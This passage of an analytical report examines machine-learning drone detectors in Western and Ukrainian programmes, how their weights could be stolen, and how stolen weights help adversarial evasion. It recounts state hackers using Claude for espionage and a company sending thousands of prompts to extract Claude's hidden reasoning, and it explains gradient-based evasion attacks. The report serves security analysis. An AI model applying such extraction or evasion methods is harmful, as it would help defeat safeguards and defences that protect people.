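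Perennial Autonomy offers a clearer American example of learned detection in the field. It too has a three-year contract for up to $500 million, covering Merops interceptor drones, Bumblebee quadcopters and Hornet strike drones (ExecutiveGov, *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM*). Forces under US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, already use the company's systems. The Department of War describes these systems as combining computer vision, radio sensing and autonomous targeting (*Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract*). In an interceptor, computer vision usually means a model that recognises the target in the drone's own camera image, so the drone can steer toward it without a pilot.

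AeroVironment has a contract with a similar ceiling. Scher (2026), in *JIATF-401 Awards $500 Million in Counter-UAS Contracts to Defend the Homeland*, reports that the first order was for its Titan system for detecting and stopping drones. Air Force Global Strike Command will receive a version called Titan MS through an $80.5 million purchase. Neither Scher nor ExecutiveGov describes how Titan detects drones.

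Two other American products had not reached that stage when their makers described them. In September 2025, L3Harris (2025) announced that it had connected its WESCAM MX cameras to Tracker, Shield AI's counter-drone software, during a Pentagon experiment. Tracker searches the cameras' visible-light and infrared images for drones. Unlike radar, the cameras transmit nothing. The two companies still planned to tune their models of how flying objects behave and to build the software into VAMPIRE, L3Harris's truck-mounted rocket launcher.

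The other product is Wraith Shield, a software upgrade for L3Harris's tactical radios. A radio that uses the company's Wraith signal already scans the airwaves for friendly radios and forms a network with them. With the upgrade, it also picks out signals that control enemy drones and shares them across the network. Up to 40 radios then transmit noise on the same channel. A drone that loses its link may circle, fly home or crash, depending on its programming. L3Harris's partner DataShapes AI trained the algorithms, and its software classifies the signals and shows the result on a soldier's device.

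More than 100,000 radios in service could take L3Harris's Wraith Shield upgrade, which turns them into counter-drone jammers, at a price in the "single-digit thousands of dollars". As of May 2026, nobody had placed a formal order and foreign sales still needed an export licence, according to Breaking Defense's *L3Harris turns handheld radios into counter-drone jammers* (2026). L3Harris planned to install the upgrade first on the RF-9820S radio later that year. The company describes it in *The Wraith Shield Advantage* (2026) as protection against drones with commercial command links, so it would not stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Because the software works without a central server, soldiers would probably carry copies of the classifier with them.

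### Ukraine

Ukraine uses at least two networks of microphones to detect drones and low-flying cruise missiles. One belongs to Zvook, the company whose recordings Vilhurin and colleagues used. Each Zvook sensor has a dish and a small computer that can run machine-learning algorithms, according to a company description reported by Janes, the defence publisher. Data on a detected target reaches Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, in less than 12 seconds. Delta's users also receive a nine-second recording so they can check the detection by ear, as Militarnyi reported in *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*.

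The other network, Sky Fortress, had about 9,500 sensors in 2024. At $400 to $500 each, they cost less than $5 million in total. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's Innovative Sky Fortress System Successfully Counters Russian Drones*, their data goes to a central system, which sends the results to gun crews' tablets. The central system could use a trained model or simply combine loudness and timing from many microphones. In United24 Media's *Sky Fortress, Ukraine's Acoustic Detection System That Tracks Drones Cheap and Fast*, an engineer at the company said NATO had committed funding for 15,000 more sensors.

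Trained camera models also guide interceptor drones. In May 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, announced an interceptor system that works with the national radar network. United24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* identifies the developer as MaXon Systems. An operator selects a radar track and orders an attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it as an enemy drone, follows it and attacks without further steering. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Next-generation interceptors* that the makers had tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region against Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

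A model of this kind needs many pictures of Shaheds, taken from the distances and angles at which an interceptor meets them, and few companies can collect these themselves. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence therefore opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a shared store that runs on software from the American company Palantir. It holds labelled visual and thermal images of aerial targets, taken from soldiers' recordings. Ukrainian developers can train and test models there after a security check (*Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). The ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 companies had gained access by June 2026. The images cover several kinds of weather, times of day and sensors, which should help models work at new sites and in new seasons.

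A second platform, Avengers Labs, is also open to foreign companies and offers millions of labelled frames from combat flights. Partners can train on them without direct access to sensitive information, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister. Raw video is sensitive because it can show where a unit operates and how it chooses targets, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. He also considers labels more important than the model, and cleaning and labelling the data among the most expensive parts of the work. A colleague, "Jack", warned against treating the collection as one general resource, since finding a distant Shahed is a different task from following a quadcopter at 200 metres.

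These arrangements protect the recordings better than the finished models. Each company has to take its trained model out of the data room to use it in an interceptor, and must then secure its own copy. Different companies' detectors may also miss the same things if they were trained on the same images.

### The Netherlands, Britain, Australia and NATO

In July 2026 the Dutch defence ministry signed a three-year contract worth more than €30 million with Intelic, an Amsterdam software company. *Software before drones* (Sawers, 2026) describes the deal as a contract for command-and-control software, which the ministry wants in place before it chooses the drones to connect to it. *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (Military Times, 2026) describes the contract as an upgrade of Dutch air defences. Both descriptions fit Intelic's program Nexus, which links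 radars, cameras and drones from different manufacturers on one screen. Intelic is also introducing its software to Ukrainian forces, some of whose units still pass on decisions by phone or chat app.

Late in September Intelic demonstrated the whole sequence, from detection to interception, at a disused airbase on the North Sea. Nexus combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified an incoming object as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone, and a person launched an AI-guided interceptor, which hit the mock target. The test showed that the parts work together, but a single interception can't establish how often they would fail.

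The Intelic contract is much smaller than the roughly €3 billion that the Netherlands has separately committed to counter-drone defences (The Next Web, 2026). Part of the Dutch effort is a contract with Anduril, an American defence company, which will supply sensors, weapons and control software as one network, according to Chomsky in *Anduril secures Dutch contract to deliver integrated counter-drone air protection systems*.

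Britain is still comparing counter-drone products through Project VANAHEIM, a joint project with the United States in which light infantry units try out equipment in realistic conditions. Thirteen suppliers worked on the project, with trials in Germany and Poland in summer 2025 and another planned in Lithuania for summer 2026. This account comes from *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, by the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl's better-documented learned system, ANVIL, helps British drones find targets on the ground rather than detecting enemy drones.

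Britain also signed an agreement with Ukraine on 24 August 2026 for access to Avengers Labs data. One of the first projects will use the data to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

Australia's Project Land 156 received funding early in 2025, and by February 2026 the armed forces had chosen eight of 20 systems and begun to issue them, according to Australia's Department of Defence (2026). They include wearable sensors, portable sensors for sites and vehicles, and handheld jammers. The equipment detects radio signals, recognises the protocol (the rules by which a drone and its controller exchange data), and works out the direction of the source. Software can recognise a known protocol by matching it against a library, without machine learning, so Land 156 may not use learned detection.

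### What the tests measured

The table below covers trials of whole systems and the two sets of results for acoustic detection near the front. It includes CURTAIN CALL, a US Africa Command prototype in which cameras and other sensors alert an operator, who launches a swarm of small drones at the attackers.

| System | Who tested it, and where | Drones flown or recorded | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
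| SkyValor | The task force with border agencies, two days in Arizona | Small drones with varied flight profiles | Detected, tracked, identified and defeated drones; no error rates |
| Tracker with L3Harris cameras | L3Harris, at a Pentagon event | Several classes, some partly hidden by buildings or clouds | Faster and at longer range than current systems; no figures |
| CURTAIN CALL | US Africa Command, five days in California | One drone, then several at once | Faster than in earlier tests; no error rates |
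| VANAHEIM | British Army with Dstl and US partners, Germany and Poland | Not stated | None |
| Land 156 | Australian Army, ten days in South Australia | Drones that attacked patrolling soldiers | Eight of 20 systems chosen; no error rates |
| Zvook network | Its military operator, in service | Not stated | About 1.6 per cent false alarms |
| Zvook research models | Researchers affiliated with Zvook, recordings from combat zones | Small drones, some on fibre-optic cable | 26 per cent of clips missed; 7 per cent of alarms false |

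For the first five rows, the public accounts do not give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, though the testers may have fuller figures in reports that are unpublished or published elsewhere. Only the L3Harris result comes purely from the vendor. The government ran the SkyValor trial, and DVIDS's *JIATF 401 Validates Next-Generation Counter-Drone Technology at Yuma* (2026), an article from the US military's media service, calls it "rigorous" without giving the number of flights. The officer who described the trial had helped bring the system to Yuma, and the task force signed the contract with CACI soon afterwards. AFRICOM wrote that the CURTAIN CALL tests had exposed technical limitations but did not list them.

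Without the number of flights, even a perfect result is hard to interpret. If a system finds all 20 drones flown in a two-day trial, the trial cannot rule out with much confidence that it misses one drone in seven, because a system that poor would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20. Ruling out a miss rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence takes 59 flights without a miss. Testing for false alarms depends on the length of the trial rather than the number of flights. A system that averages three false alarms in two days has about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in a two-day trial, and at an airbase it would produce more than ten a week. These calculations assume that the flights are independent. If misses cluster, as they do with infrared cameras, 59 flights are too few.

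The 1.6 per cent figure for the Zvook network has a different problem, because it could mean two things. If it is the share of all nine-second recordings that wrongly raise an alarm, each sensor would raise about 154 false alarms a day. If it is the share of alarms that are false, only about one alarm in 62 is wrong. The second reading is more likely, since no crew could work with that many false alarms. Even so, 1.6 per cent is surprisingly low compared with the 7 per cent in Vilhurin and colleagues' tests, which used a newer and more elaborate model. The difference may be due to the targets, since Zvook built its network for cruise missiles and drones at low altitude, many of them far louder than the small drones in those tests. The operator gave his figure in 2024, and neither he nor the company has to count the drones that the microphones missed.

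Some other impressive figures measure interception rather than detection. Ukrainian forces brought down 80 of 84 drones in one attack in which Sky Fortress supplied data, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calculates that they intercepted 91.5 per cent of Russian long-range drones in May 2026. Radar crews, observers, gunners, jammers and interceptor pilots all contributed to such results. A drone may be detected and still get through, or be jammed without anyone having noticed it. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 drones in May, but calculating a hit rate would also require the number of interceptors launched.

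Two percentages from the defence ministry could be mistaken for drone detection rates. The "95 per cent" attached to MaXon's interceptor is the share of the interception process that is automated. Rozouvan reports the ministry's claim that a system trained on Avengers Labs data detects 70 per cent of targets in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. Those targets are mostly vehicles, infantry and other things filmed by drones, so the figure does not show how well the system would detect a drone in the sky.

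Better figures could come from the common testing standards that the task force adopted in 2026 (ExecutiveGov), or from Falcon Peak 26.2, another American counter-drone experiment, which ended at Yuma Proving Ground in September (Emery, 2026, *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*). NATO's lessons paper *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises to check sensors and their operators under realistic conditions. The useful result for a buyer would be a count of drones flown, drones missed and false alarms per day, broken down by drone type and weather.

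### Who decides to fire

In every programme whose public description covers the final decision to attack, a person makes that decision, though at different moments. The Department of War states that soldiers decide whether to use lethal force with Perennial Autonomy's systems. Africa Command's swarm launched only after an operator had approved the target. In the Dutch test, a person launched the interceptor after image recognition had confirmed the target, and so could take the model's output into account.

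MaXon's interceptor reverses this order. The operator, relying mostly on radar, approves a track, and the model on the interceptor then identifies the drone in flight. If the model picks out a different drone nearby, perhaps a Ukrainian one, the interceptor attacks a target that nobody approved, unless the operator can still call it off. The American task force's handbook gives AI a smaller role.

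Faster drones make it harder to keep a person checking alarms by ear. In an invented example, a forward microphone detects a jet-powered drone five kilometres from its target, flying at 500 kilometres an hour, so the drone arrives in 36 seconds. If the alarm takes the full 12 seconds to reach Delta and an operator listens to the whole nine-second recording, 15 seconds remain to choose a weapon, launch it and hit the drone. Listening takes a quarter of the available time. A propeller drone at 180 kilometres an hour would leave 79 seconds after the same steps, enough for the check to be practical.

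Maurits Korthals Altes, Intelic's founder, told Military Times that the Dutch sequence could run without a person, and that at high speeds "you need a more autonomous system". He sells such systems, but the arithmetic supports part of his argument, most strongly for the last seconds of flight, when a pilot is unlikely to hit a fast target by hand. The case for taking the launch decision away from a person is weaker, because earlier detection can give the crew more time. Each additional kilometre of warning adds about seven seconds against the jet-powered drone, and getting sensor data to the screen faster also helps.

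A commander can also authorize attacks in advance, as with the US Army's "weapons free" order. If software applied such an order automatically, the commander's decision would cover an area and a period of time, and the detector's threshold would determine which objects were attacked. A false alarm that now takes up nine seconds of an operator's listening time would then waste an interceptor and might destroy a friendly drone.

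## How detection models and software get out of defence contractors

A drone detector usually passes through a developer, an integrator and a depot before it reaches a soldier. An opponent who wants a copy can break into one of these organisations, use someone who works there, or capture a detector. With a working detector, the opponent can also train a near-copy on its outputs for many inputs, or take measurements from the chip that runs it. The entries in this table are inferences from how companies usually store and ship such software.

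| Route | What a thief could get | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a developer or supplier | Weights, source code, training data, documents | Logins from unfamiliar devices, unusual transfers |
| Insider, recruit or planted device | Whatever that person can open, or says aloud | Often nothing, because the access is legitimate |
| Captured equipment | Compiled model, preprocessing code, thresholds | A missing set |
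| Model extraction | A near-copy with different weights | Unusual inputs, if the device logs them and someone reads the log |
| Measurements on a running chip | Architecture, and in some experiments weights | A missing set |

### A stolen kit for a drone vision system

The closest public case to the theft of a drone detector came to light because the thieves used a commercial AI system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, criminals and others whom the American company caught misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic classes the operation as Russian espionage and considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute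 to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

The group repeatedly went after companies that supply drone makers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, targeted a military drone maker, and stole a complete software development kit (SDK) for a drone vision system. An SDK contains the libraries, documents and tools that other companies use to build on a product. The group then spent several days reverse-engineering the vision system and recovered its architecture, hardware parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic adds that the group seemed particularly interested in firmware, the software built into a device, for drone control and AI vision.

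Developers make SDKs for others to use, so customers and integrators usually hold copies too. Parts and supplier lists can also help a spy plan further thefts, because they name smaller companies that may hold related files behind weaker defences.

However, the case does not establish that a drone detector was stolen. The software belonged to a drone's own vision system, and Anthropic does not say whether that system detected ground vehicles, detected other drones, or only helped the aircraft navigate. Nor does Anthropic say that the group obtained model weights. Some vision SDKs include a compiled model that customers can run, while others contain only the code for communicating with a model stored on the device. The "product architecture" that the group recovered is probably the design of the whole product, meaning its parts and how they connect. The group may or may not have found the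 architecture of the neural network, meaning how its layers are arranged.

Anthropic is also the only source for the SDK theft. Martin and The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* both repeat its account. Microsoft separately investigated one part of the campaign, an operation against hotel Wi-Fi, and linked it to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's description of the group and its methods but do not confirm what the group stole from drone companies. Anthropic was unusually well placed to observe the group, which did much of its work through Claude, including, by Martin's account, the reverse-engineering. The company also has little obvious reason to invent a case in which its own product helped Russian spies. But it could only observe what passed through its models, and it does not name the companies that lost data,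 so outsiders cannot ask them.

The group sent phishing messages that abused the sign-in process for cloud email, then registered its own devices in the victims' accounts, so changing the password alone might not have locked it out. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic and tried to install malware on their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in people connected to Ukraine, including drone manufacturers. An engineer who takes a laptop to a trade fair and uses the hotel Wi-Fi can therefore expose files that are well protected at the company's own site.

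Anthropic says the group also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A spy agency that used to need weeks to find one useful folder in that much data may now need days, which leaves the victim less time to replace passwords, warn suppliers or change a design.

### Break-ins at drone makers and their suppliers

GTG-20006 is one of many groups interested in drone companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, published in February 2026, reports that organisations that work with drones are a focus of Russian hackers. These hackers attack defence companies directly and imitate their products to deceive soldiers. Page (2026), in *Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors*, covers the same findings in more detail. Since January 2025, a suspected Russian group that Google calls UNC5976 has used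 websites that imitate defence contractors and telecom companies in Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and Norway to collect passwords.

Some of the bait is aimed at people who work on drone defence. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group TEMP.Vermin has spread malware using material about drone production, anti-drone systems and video surveillance. The bait shows whom the hackers want to reach, but not whether they got in or were looking for detection models. They might equally have wanted delivery dates or unit locations.

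The GhostShell campaign works in a similar way. 24 Канал's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* reports that since February 2026 hackers have sent Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies archives that appear to come from Besomar, a maker of interceptor drones. The archives contain a PDF with instructions for setting up drones. While the victim reads it, three hidden programs download. They map the network, avoid the antivirus software, steal data and give the hackers control of the computer. *GhostShell (MB-0009)* (2026), by the security company SOC Prime, also describes an operation against Ukraine's drone sector that uses documents in a drone company's name.

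The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал says the choice of target makes it clear that Russian intelligence is behind GhostShell. The target alone is weak evidence, since other states and criminals could also use or sell Ukrainian drone designs. Analysts distinguished GhostShell from other groups by its digital certificates and encryption methods, which are harder to fake than the language of a document. These indicate that one team is responsible but do not show who funds it. Neither account lists what the hackers took.

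China-linked groups have broken into more defence and aerospace organisations over the past two years than groups from any other country that Google tracks. Page reports that they often enter through routers, VPN appliances and other devices at the edge of a company's network, which frequently lack security monitoring. Google's analysts believe that Chinese groups have exploited more than two dozen previously unknown flaws in such devices since 2020. A contractor that monitors every laptop may still not detect an intruder who enters this way until he reaches the server that holds the training data.

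The weak point can also be a company outside the defence industry. Anthropic describes criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group who broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, the criminals used one stolen developer token, a digital key that lets software log in, to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Many developers train models on rented cloud computers, so one leaked token could expose the weights, training data and code together.

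The largest claimed theft from a drone maker was from Gaskar Group, a Russian company that supplies drones to Russia's forces. In July 2025, two pro-Ukrainian hacker groups, BO Team and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, said they had broken into the company. Ukraine's military intelligence agency confirmed taking part and said it had passed drone designs, source code and employee records to Ukraine's defence forces, according to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025). Gaskar acknowledged only an attempted attack and said its factories had not stopped. The hackers published samples, including what they said were scans of employees' passports. If genuine, the samples show that the hackers reached some files, but they do not confirm the rest of the claim.

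A source in Ukrainian military intelligence said the attackers had accessed more than 47 terabytes of technical data (Denisova, in *Ukrainian cyberattack 'paralyzes' major Russian drone supplier, source claims*). In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian hackers say they compromised a major Russian drone company*, BO Team said it had destroyed 47 terabytes, 10 of them backups. Neither figure measures how much the attackers copied, and nothing published establishes that amount.

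Copying all 47 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four days, and someone watching the network might well notice. Copying the 40-megabyte weights file from the first section would take about a third of a second. An alarm for large transfers would therefore miss the theft of a small detector's weights, which may be the company's most valuable file.

Gaskar makes drones rather than drone detectors. If the claims are true, the stolen source code could help Ukraine detect the company's drones, because engineers who know how a drone's radio link works can build a better signature library or record better training data. A theft from a detector maker would instead help drones evade detection.

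### Recruits, insiders and a bugged office

Attackers can also get in by deceiving employees who already have access. In October 2025, researchers reported that the Lazarus Group, which North Korea allegedly sponsors, had approached staff of at least three European drone makers with fake offers of senior jobs at defence and aerospace companies. Crowell & Moring's *North Korean Threat Actors Target European Drone Makers* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the aim as stealing proprietary information and manufacturing know-how. For the attack to work, only one employee has to open a file or run a program presented as part of the job application.

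A second North Korean method is to have workers obtain remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts these workers among the threats to defence firms, along with Iranian spies who imitate recruitment websites and hackers who email contractors' employees at their private addresses. Page notes that much of this happens outside the systems that a company's security team monitors.

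The engineers who train the models are probably a detector developer's most exposed employees. A soldier can lose a fielded set that holds a compiled copy of the model, but an engineer may have access to the weights, the training recordings, the preprocessing code and the list of drones that the current version misses. That list would save a thief a lot of testing.

A microphone can collect some of the same information. In 2026 the Ukrainian company TechEx reported that Russian intelligence agents had hidden a listening device and other equipment in its chief engineer's office. TechEx makes the Striker Mini, an interceptor drone that flies at up to 325 kilometres an hour, and the Stalker series, which pilots control through optical fibre. According to the company's account in 24 Канал's *Спецслужбы России пытались похитить секретные технологии оборонной компании TechEx*, the Russians wanted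 design documents, engineering work, supply routes, partners' names, and information on which units used its products. TechEx does not identify who got into the office to plant the device.

Ukraine's security service had warned TechEx in advance, and together they fed the listeners false information for a long time. After TechEx disclosed the operation, Russian channels published what they presented as a large leak of its data. TechEx said the material was the decoy it had prepared (24 Канал, *Масштабного зливу не було*). The company also reported attacks on its servers, threats to employees, and signs that people inside Ukraine had acted as go-betweens.

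The decoy story is plausible, and unnamed sources told 24 Канал that the security service had stopped a broad intelligence operation. But a company that had suffered a real leak would also have a reason to call the stolen files fake. Customers cannot check the claim without seeing both sets of documents, and the Russians cannot easily tell which of their files are real. A model file would be somewhat easier to test, since a thief could run it on recordings of his own drones and check whether it recognised them, though a good score would not prove that the army uses that version.

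In June 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a French factory of Delair, which supplies drones to Ukraine. The authorities later detained a Belarusian citizen there who, according to 24 Канал, had been spying on secret developments. The outlet does not say what he obtained.

### Capture of equipment

An opponent can bypass the contractor by capturing counter-drone sets and examining them, as the US Army does with the wrecks of enemy drones. If a set works without a network, the opponent then has a copy of the weights in some form, but may still have to get past encryption or work out how the manufacturer packaged the file.

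Russian hackers already exploit captured devices for purposes other than stealing detection models. The Hacker News reports that APT44, a Russian group also known as Sandworm, has tried to extract Telegram and Signal messages from devices that were probably obtained during ground operations in Ukraine. The case shows that Russia can get devices from the battlefield to people who can extract data from them.

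The risk of losing a model depends more on the number of copies than on the care that any one unit takes. Suppose an army has 500 sets with the same detector, and each set has a one-in-5,000 chance per month of falling into enemy hands intact. Over a year the army should expect to lose 1.2 sets, and the chance of losing at least one is about 70 per cent. With 20 sets, the chance is about 5 per cent. Since every set holds the same weights, the first loss exposes the whole model, and later losses expose only newer versions.

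The more than 100,000 L3Harris radios that could take the Wraith Shield upgrade would be an extreme case, since soldiers carry them into places where they may have to abandon them. The army also expects to lose almost every interceptor drone it uses. If an interceptor comes down in enemy-held territory and its model survives the impact, the enemy can recover the model without a fight. This is less likely with interceptors that defend cities far from the front, since they mostly fall on friendly ground.

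A captured model also goes out of date. If the developer retrains the detector every few months, an opponent who needs longer than that to extract the weights may be studying a version no longer in use. This protects the army less when consecutive versions are similar, and a new version trained mostly on the same data may share many of the old one's blind spots.

### Model extraction through queries

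Model extraction lets an opponent who can use a detector copy its behaviour without reading its weights, which may be in an encrypted file or on someone else's server. The opponent collects many inputs, records the detector's output for each, and trains another network to produce the same outputs. The resulting network, called a surrogate model, has different weights but makes similar decisions.

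The largest public examples involve language models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly training their models on Claude's answers, which it calls illicit distillation. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's experiments indicated that a model can become much more capable with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the company does not say how many fewer.

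One of the accused companies also ran something like a controlled trial, sending Claude more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different way to make it reveal its internal reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. Anthropic blocked the great majority, but some worked, and the company then used those for a larger campaign. The attacker had the advantage because it could make thousands of attempts at low cost and needed only a few to succeed.

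Anyone with an account can query a language model on the internet, but an opponent would need a physical unit, a server login or an SDK that includes the model to query a military drone detector. Most counter-drone systems also reveal less in each answer. A yes-or-no alarm gives at most one bit of information, while the boxes and scores of a YOLO detector give many more.

An attacker could not realistically make an exact copy of the radar model of Tong and colleagues by flying real drones past a captured radar and recording its yes-or-no answers. The model has 169,000 weights of four bytes each, or about 5.4 million bits, so determining every bit from these answers alone would in general take at least 5.4 million answers. Each answer requires five radar scans, or 10 seconds, so the attacker would need about 1.7 years of continuous flying.

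A near-copy is a more modest goal, since it only has to match the original on the drones the attacker cares about. If 10,000 answers were enough, an army could collect them in about 28 hours of live flights. If the attacker could feed recorded data straight into the software at 100 inputs a second, it would take less than two minutes. An SDK that accepts recorded data would therefore be useful to a thief even if he couldn't open the model inside it. It would also run on his own computer, where the developer, unlike Anthropic, couldn't count his queries or cancel his account.

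It is unknown whether 10,000 answers would be enough to copy a military detector. The number needed depends on how varied the attacker's inputs are, how much the detector reveals, and how closely the copy has to match. An attacker who can record only his own drones would learn little beyond how the detector treats them, but that may be all he wants to know.

### Leakage from a running chip

Encryption protects a model in storage, but in most devices the chip has to work on the decrypted weights. The chip's power consumption and the electromagnetic field around it change slightly with the calculations it performs. Someone who holds the device can measure these changes, known as a side channel, and infer what the chip is doing without reading the file.

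In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested this on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip that runs trained networks inside cameras and other devices. They recorded the electromagnetic field around the chip while it ran a network. They then reconstructed the network one layer at a time by comparing the recordings with those from candidate layers. They recovered the layers' types, sizes and other settings with 99.91 per cent accuracy, including for networks new to the method.

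The researchers had the chip on a laboratory bench, where they could place a probe close to it and run it as often as they liked. They obtained the network's architecture but not its weights, so someone who repeated the experiment on a captured detector would still have to train the network. Horváth and colleagues went further in *BarraCUDA* (2025), where they report recovering weights from networks on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics chip, also by measuring its electromagnetic field.

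Neither experiment used a military device. A ruggedised set may be harder to measure because of metal shielding, several chips running at once and software that the attacker cannot control. For most thieves this route is a last resort, since reading an unencrypted file from a captured set is far easier. An army that had encrypted its models well would therefore be more likely to face it. An opponent who had captured several sets could damage some while learning how to take the measurements, and would need to succeed only once, since all the sets hold the same weights.

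### No public case of stolen counter-drone weights

A news search for break-ins at counter-drone firms found no case of stolen drone-detector weights. It did find a cyberattack on Quantum Systems, a German maker of reconnaissance and interceptor drones, which said it had contained the attack (Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (2026)). A single search can miss cases, especially those reported only in the local press or court records.

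A thorough search might miss a real theft because the company may not have noticed a 40-megabyte copy, or may have good reasons for keeping quiet, including secrecy rules, an ongoing investigation or concern about the next contract. The public knows of the SDK theft only because an AI company investigated the misuse of its own product and chose to publish what it found. Martin reports that David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless governments encourage or require it.

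The lack of publicly known thefts is good evidence that few have happened only if such thefts often become public. If ten had taken place and each had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that the public knew of none, so the lack of known cases would be weak evidence against ten thefts. If each had a three-in-ten chance, the figure would fall to about 3 per cent, and the evidence would be fairly good. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say which rate is closer to the truth.

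## What stolen weights add to an attempt to evade a detector

With a drone detector's weights, a thief can calculate how each small change in the sensor data would move the detector's score, and use this to search for a small change that hides a drone. An attacker without the weights can train his own detector, find a change that fools it, and hope that the same change fools the real one. The most direct measurement of how much the weights help comes from radio detection, where Gazit and colleagues attacked five detectors with varying amounts of knowledge about them. The weights made a large difference in simulation, but in a live test the attack nearly always worked without them.

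### How the weights show which changes matter

Take an invented detector with three inputs, which computes the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1x₃

and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. A drone produces the inputs 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, so its score is 1.45. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. If he knows the weights, he lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂. The score falls to 0.94 and the alarm stays silent. If he does not know them and simply lowers all three inputs, the score rises to 1.54, and his drone is slightly easier to detect than before.

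A neural network has many layers instead of one line of arithmetic, but for small changes it often behaves much like this. The gradient, a list of how fast the score rises as each input rises, takes the place of the three weights. Someone with the weights can compute the whole list in about the time it takes to run the detector a few times. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights and reduce the error on a fixed set of examples. An evasion attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to reduce the score.

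Tiny changes can have a large effect because a detector has so many inputs. The spectrograms in Gazit and colleagues' experiment had 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Suppose that every pixel influences the score equally strongly, some upward and some downward. If an attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The total effect of the directed changes grows with the number of pixels, but that of random changes typically grows only with its square root, so with about a million pixels the directed changes typically have 1,024 times the effect. The real advantage is smaller, because some pixels matter far more than others and the network's response stops being proportional to the changes as they grow. The example still explains how a disturbance as weak as background noise can hide a signal.

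In general form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the sensor recording, s is the detector's score for the drone, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The limit stands for what the attacker can do physically without giving himself away. A powerful jammer can hide any radio signal, but it also tells the defenders that someone is jamming. For a camera, the limit might be the part of the drone's surface that can carry a pattern.

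An attacker usually cannot compute a new change for every recording while the drone is in the air, so he prepares a single change in advance that lowers the detector's average score over many recordings. He needs the model only during this preparation and can run a copy on a computer far from the front.

The attacker also has to alter the physical radio signal, before the preprocessing code turns it into a spectrogram. Most earlier studies of radio classifiers altered the spectrogram's pixels or the network's internal data, and it is hard to turn an altered spectrogram back into a signal a transmitter can send. Gazit and colleagues calculated the change to make to the radio signal itself, tracing its effect through the preprocessing code to the detector's score.

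### Attackers without the weights

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has its weights, a grey-box attacker knows its architecture but not its weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and calculate the attack on that. The attack may also work on the target, which is called transfer, because detectors that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up on similar features.

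Papers use labels such as "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of patches that hide cars from aerial cameras, the grey-box attacker can obtain the pretrained model that the defender started from and collect equivalent training data, but lacks the defender's final weights. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), black-box attackers include both those who rely on transfer and send the target no inputs, and those who query the target and adjust their inputs based on its answers.

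The description in *ARMOR* fits drone detection well, because developers often start with the kind of pretrained network that an outsider can download, as Gazit and colleagues did. A thief who takes such a detector gains only the changes from the developer's own training and the knowledge of which network the developer chose.

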